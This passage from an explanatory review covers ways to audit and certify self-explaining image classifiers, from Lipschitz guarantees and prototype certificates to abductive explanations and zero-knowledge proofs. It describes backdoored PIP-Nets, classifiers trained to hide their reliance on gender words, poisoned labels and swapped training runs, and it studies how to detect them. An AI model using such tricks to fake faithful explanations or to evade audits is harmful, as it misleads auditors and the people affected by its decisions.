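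For other models, the auditor can delete the displayed reasons and recompute the answer. With a prototype network, this means setting the displayed prototypes' scores to zero. If the answer stays the same and the model's confidence hardly changes, the evidence left out of the display was enough to decide the answer. The displayed prototypes may still have mattered, since two pieces of evidence can each be sufficient. Pruthi and colleagues did something similar when they set the attention on pronouns to zero.

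Deleting the displayed part doesn't expose a selector that uses a comma to mean "positive", because the answer does depend on the comma. To catch such a code, the auditor has to keep the displayed part and change everything else, as Azzolin and colleagues' test does, or use a hostile selector like Morgana.

If the auditor also has the training photographs, they can check that every prototype matches a real training patch. The standard bird collection has 11,788 photographs and ProtoPNet divides each into 49 patches, so comparing every patch with 2,000 prototypes takes about 1.2 billion comparisons, which is little work for a modern computer. A developer could still evade the check by adding the substitutes to the declared training data.

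### Checking how the model was trained

Many of the deliberate spoofs are obvious in the training objective. Pruthi and colleagues trained their models with a penalty on attention to gender words, and the objective for the backdoored PIP-Nets had separate terms for images with the trigger. An auditor who sees the real training code could find these terms without knowing anything about birds or skin lesions. The auditor could also check settings, such as the weight on the concept error, and look for poisoned labels like CAT's in the data.

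This kind of inspection misses problems that arise from an ordinary objective, such as L2X's single-pixel code or the leakage in sequentially trained CBMs. An auditor can look for these by retraining the model under changed conditions. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains with shuffled concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance (10% on a task with ten classes), so any accuracy above that is leakage. However, the retrained model has different parameters from the one on sale, so this tests the training method rather than the product itself.

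The records may also be false. A developer could show the auditor an honest training run and then sell a model from a different run, so the auditor needs a way to link the records to the finished parameters.

### Deriving a guarantee

These tests try only particular inputs or changes, and a cleverer attacker might find others. Defences against attacks on a model's answer have a poor record against stronger attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Croce and Hein retested 49 defences in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, and for eight it was more than 30 percentage points lower.

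A mathematical guarantee covers every attack up to a certain size. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much a network can amplify a change. If the input changes by a distance r, the output changes by at most L × r.

Suppose a CBM gives "bone spur" a score of 0.8 and treats a concept as present if its score is at least 0.5. The score is 0.3 from the threshold. If the network that scores the concept has a constant of 50, an attacker can flip the concept only if

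50r ≥ 0.3, and therefore r ≥ 0.006

No perturbation smaller than 0.006 can flip it, whatever method the attacker uses.

How useful the guarantee is depends on how it measures distance. If r is the largest change to any pixel, 0.006 is about a fifth of the change that Hoffmann and colleagues allowed in their attack on ProtoPNet. If r is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the guarantee is far weaker. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, and the smallest possible change to one of them is usually 1/255. Changing three of them by that amount gives a length of √3/255, or about 0.0068, which is outside the guarantee.

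*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of this guarantee for classifiers with any number of classes. The leading score can fall while another score rises, so their Lipschitz constants add. If each score has a constant of 50, a lead of 0.3 guarantees an unchanged answer only for perturbations smaller than 0.003.

Calculating L exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no known method is fast in every case. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit, but often a very loose one. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the limit is 1,024, even if the network never amplifies anything that much. Developers can instead build networks from layers with known, small constants. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a network can produce a guarantee in a single run on the input.

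Even a strong guarantee of this kind only shows that a score is stable. A network that outputs the same high bone spur score for every knee has a constant of zero, so no attack can change the score. A developer who trained a network to give a false concept could get that concept certified.

Many published guarantees also protect the answer and leave the explanation uncovered. Zhang and colleagues certified CBMs with randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy versions of an input and takes the most common answer. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, the result cannot change within a distance of

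R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. Because the method estimates these probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, which is 95% in this study.

Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the input of an image generator rather than to the pixels. On bird images, the ordinary classifier generally had larger guaranteed distances than the CBM. They also certified how many concepts could change in the generated image before the predicted class changed, and the CBM had no consistent advantage there either. Neither result guarantees that the displayed concepts stay the same.

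### Certified prototype classifiers

Prototype classifiers without an encoder can give guarantees with almost no extra computation. In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) studied models that compare an image's pixels directly with stored prototypes and predict the class of the nearest one.

Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of a different class. A perturbation of size r can increase d₁ by at most r and reduce d₂ by at most r. The answer therefore cannot change if

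r < (d₂ − d₁)/2

The model has already calculated both distances, so the guarantee takes almost no extra computation. The table shows the share of test images that the models classified correctly and the share they were guaranteed to classify correctly under any attack of the stated size.

| Images | Attack size | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 per pixel | 96.3% | 79.4% |
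| Handwritten digits | Euclidean length 1.58 | 97.1% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 40.7% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 36/255 | 59.5% | 44.0% |

The first guarantee is fairly tight, since a real attack reduced accuracy on the digits to 83.6%. But the models recognised CIFAR-10's small photographs poorly even without an attack. A neural network certified by randomised smoothing reached 80.5% accuracy on them, with 65.6% guaranteed, though it needed 100 runs per image.

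Saralajew and colleagues reported model sizes of 1.0 to 3.9 million parameters and expected difficulties with larger datasets such as ImageNet. They also found that prototypes alone don't make a model robust. A prototype model trained with a different objective classified 98.3% of digits correctly, but an attack reduced this to zero.

The same argument could apply to the explanation. If d₂ is the distance to the second-nearest prototype of *any* class, the inequality guarantees that the model keeps displaying the same nearest prototype. The gap between d₂ and the distance to the nearest prototype is probably much smaller in a model with 128 prototypes per class, and Saralajew and colleagues did not measure it.

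In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) improved the guarantees and also used a perceptual distance, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. With this distance, a prototype classifier reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a guaranteed accuracy of 40.5%. The guarantee covers images that are close by this distance, so it doesn't translate directly into a limit on pixel changes.

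Modern prototype networks compare internal representations, so a guarantee about distances between representations doesn't limit the effect of a small change in the pixels. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove that a Lipschitz constant for the encoder extends the guarantee to the image. If the prototype classifier tolerates changes of up to ε in the representation and the encoder's Lipschitz constant is L, the whole model tolerates changes of up to ε/L in the image.

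Their training method adds random noise to each training image and penalises the encoder if the representation changes too much. The encoders were small, with two convolutional layers for digits and three for photographs. Without an attack, accuracy was about 98% on digits and about 70% on both CIFAR-10 and a small set of larger photographs. Combining prototypes with Lipschitz training resisted attacks better than the alternatives did. However, the researchers tested only a simple one-step attack and still considered the robustness unsatisfactory.

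*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, an extended study from November 2026, used stronger attacks. On digits, the combined model kept 52.9% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.2, while the models without the Lipschitz constraint failed almost completely. Neither study provides certified accuracy. Random noise tests the constraint at only some of the points around each image, so the encoder may violate it elsewhere. The extended study describes its robustness as "empirical rather than certified".

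### How many prototypes it takes to fix an answer

Another kind of guarantee concerns whether the displayed reasons are sufficient. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* gives an example with two species of penguin. For one photograph, the network has these prototype scores:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
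| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal penguin, so the network classifies the photograph as a royal penguin. If it displays only the highest score, the reader sees a royal beak with a score of 8. Another photograph could have scores of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch, with the other scores unchanged. The display would be identical, but the network would classify this photograph as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115.

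An abductive latent explanation is a list of scores that rules this out. For ProtoPNet, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the prototype with the highest score.
2. Assume that every unlisted prototype could have any score from zero up to the lowest score on the list.
3. For each rival class, choose the possible scores that favour it most.
4. If the original answer still wins against every rival, stop. Otherwise, add the prototype with the next highest score and repeat from step 2.

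In the penguin example, the royal beak score alone does not guarantee the royal penguin prediction. The other scores could be as high as 8, and the emperor penguin could then win by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch score limits the remaining scores to 3. The royal penguin then wins by 95 to 81 even in its worst case, so these two scores are sufficient. The neck patch is evidence against the answer, but it belongs in the explanation because it limits how strong the remaining opposing evidence could be.

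Real networks need much longer lists. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation from this algorithm.

| Images | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 25 | 12 | 141 |
| Pets | 78 | 68 | 123 |
| Birds | 239 | 217 | 352 |
| Flowers | 288 | 194 | 526 |

*Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a less accurate bird network, in which explanations needed 427 of 2,000 prototypes on average. The ten most similar prototypes were never enough. The researchers concede that a list of hundreds of prototypes can't be called interpretable. Its length may still be a useful warning, because wrong predictions tend to need longer lists.

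A second algorithm uses distances between individual patches and prototypes. If a patch is very close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from a second, the patch must also be far from the second. This can rule out many possibilities at once, but the algorithm still needed an average of 671 patch-prototype pairs for correct bird predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

The length of an explanation depends heavily on the network's design. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) needed an average of 314 prototypes per explanation for ProtoPNet on birds but only 18 for PIP-Net. They attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its output layer, whose weights are never negative and mostly zero. The simpler algorithm took about a second per image for both networks. The distance-based one took up to 41 minutes on average for ProtoPNet and ran out of time for two other designs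 on birds.

These explanations reveal when a display omits important prototypes, but Soria, Chihani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the encoder represents the image properly. A bird classifier with car prototypes would still have valid sufficient explanations, made of headlights and doors. PIP-Net had the shortest explanations in this comparison, yet Baniecki and Biecek hid a backdoor in it. For an image with the trigger, a list of sufficient scores would correctly explain the wrong diagnosis but would not show that the trigger had produced those scores.

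### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Most of these checks need access that companies may refuse in order to protect their models. Yadav and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. In their system, ExpProof, a bank proves that it computed an explanation correctly while keeping its model secret:

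1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.
2. A customer submits their data and a random number.
3. The bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

If ExpProof's check succeeds, the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, a post-hoc method that runs the model on many inputs similar to the customer's and fits a simple linear model to the results. A dishonest bank could normally choose inputs that make its model look fair. ExpProof prevents this by generating the inputs from random numbers supplied by both the bank and the customer.

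With 300 similar inputs, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to create a proof. The proof took up about 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in about 0.12 seconds. A more elaborate version, which first searches for a similar input with a different decision, took almost five minutes. These times are for neural networks with at most 23 input features and two layers of 16 units each. Such networks have fewer than 1,000 parameters, while the encoders in image models can have tens of millions.

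This approach might suit a self-explaining model better than LIME, because the model computes its explanation as part of computing its answer. One proof could cover both the explanation and the answer, whereas LIME needs a prediction for each of the 300 similar inputs. Yadav and colleagues did not test this.

ExpProof acknowledges its main limit, which is that a developer can train a model to make biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations. Its proof would then confirm that the misleading explanation came from the committed model. For example, if a bank committed to one of Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated classifiers, a similar proof for attention weights would show that the word "she" received almost no attention.

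To prevent this, Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such proofs for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. These proofs show that a model was trained on a committed dataset with a specified algorithm, without revealing the dataset. Someone still has to inspect the data, since the proof can't show whether the labels were poisoned.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the idea to large language models. Its proofs stop a trainer from substituting other parameters, changing the declared objective, or claiming a result on public text that the model doesn't achieve. To rule out an extra penalty during training, the proof would have to cover the training steps as well as the final result on the declared objective, because Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers stayed accurate despite such a penalty.

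### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role, but that wording doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful. Article 74 gives national authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and to the source code under stricter conditions, so an authority could run many of the tests above. The person who receives the explanation has no such access. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2, 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can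 now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).
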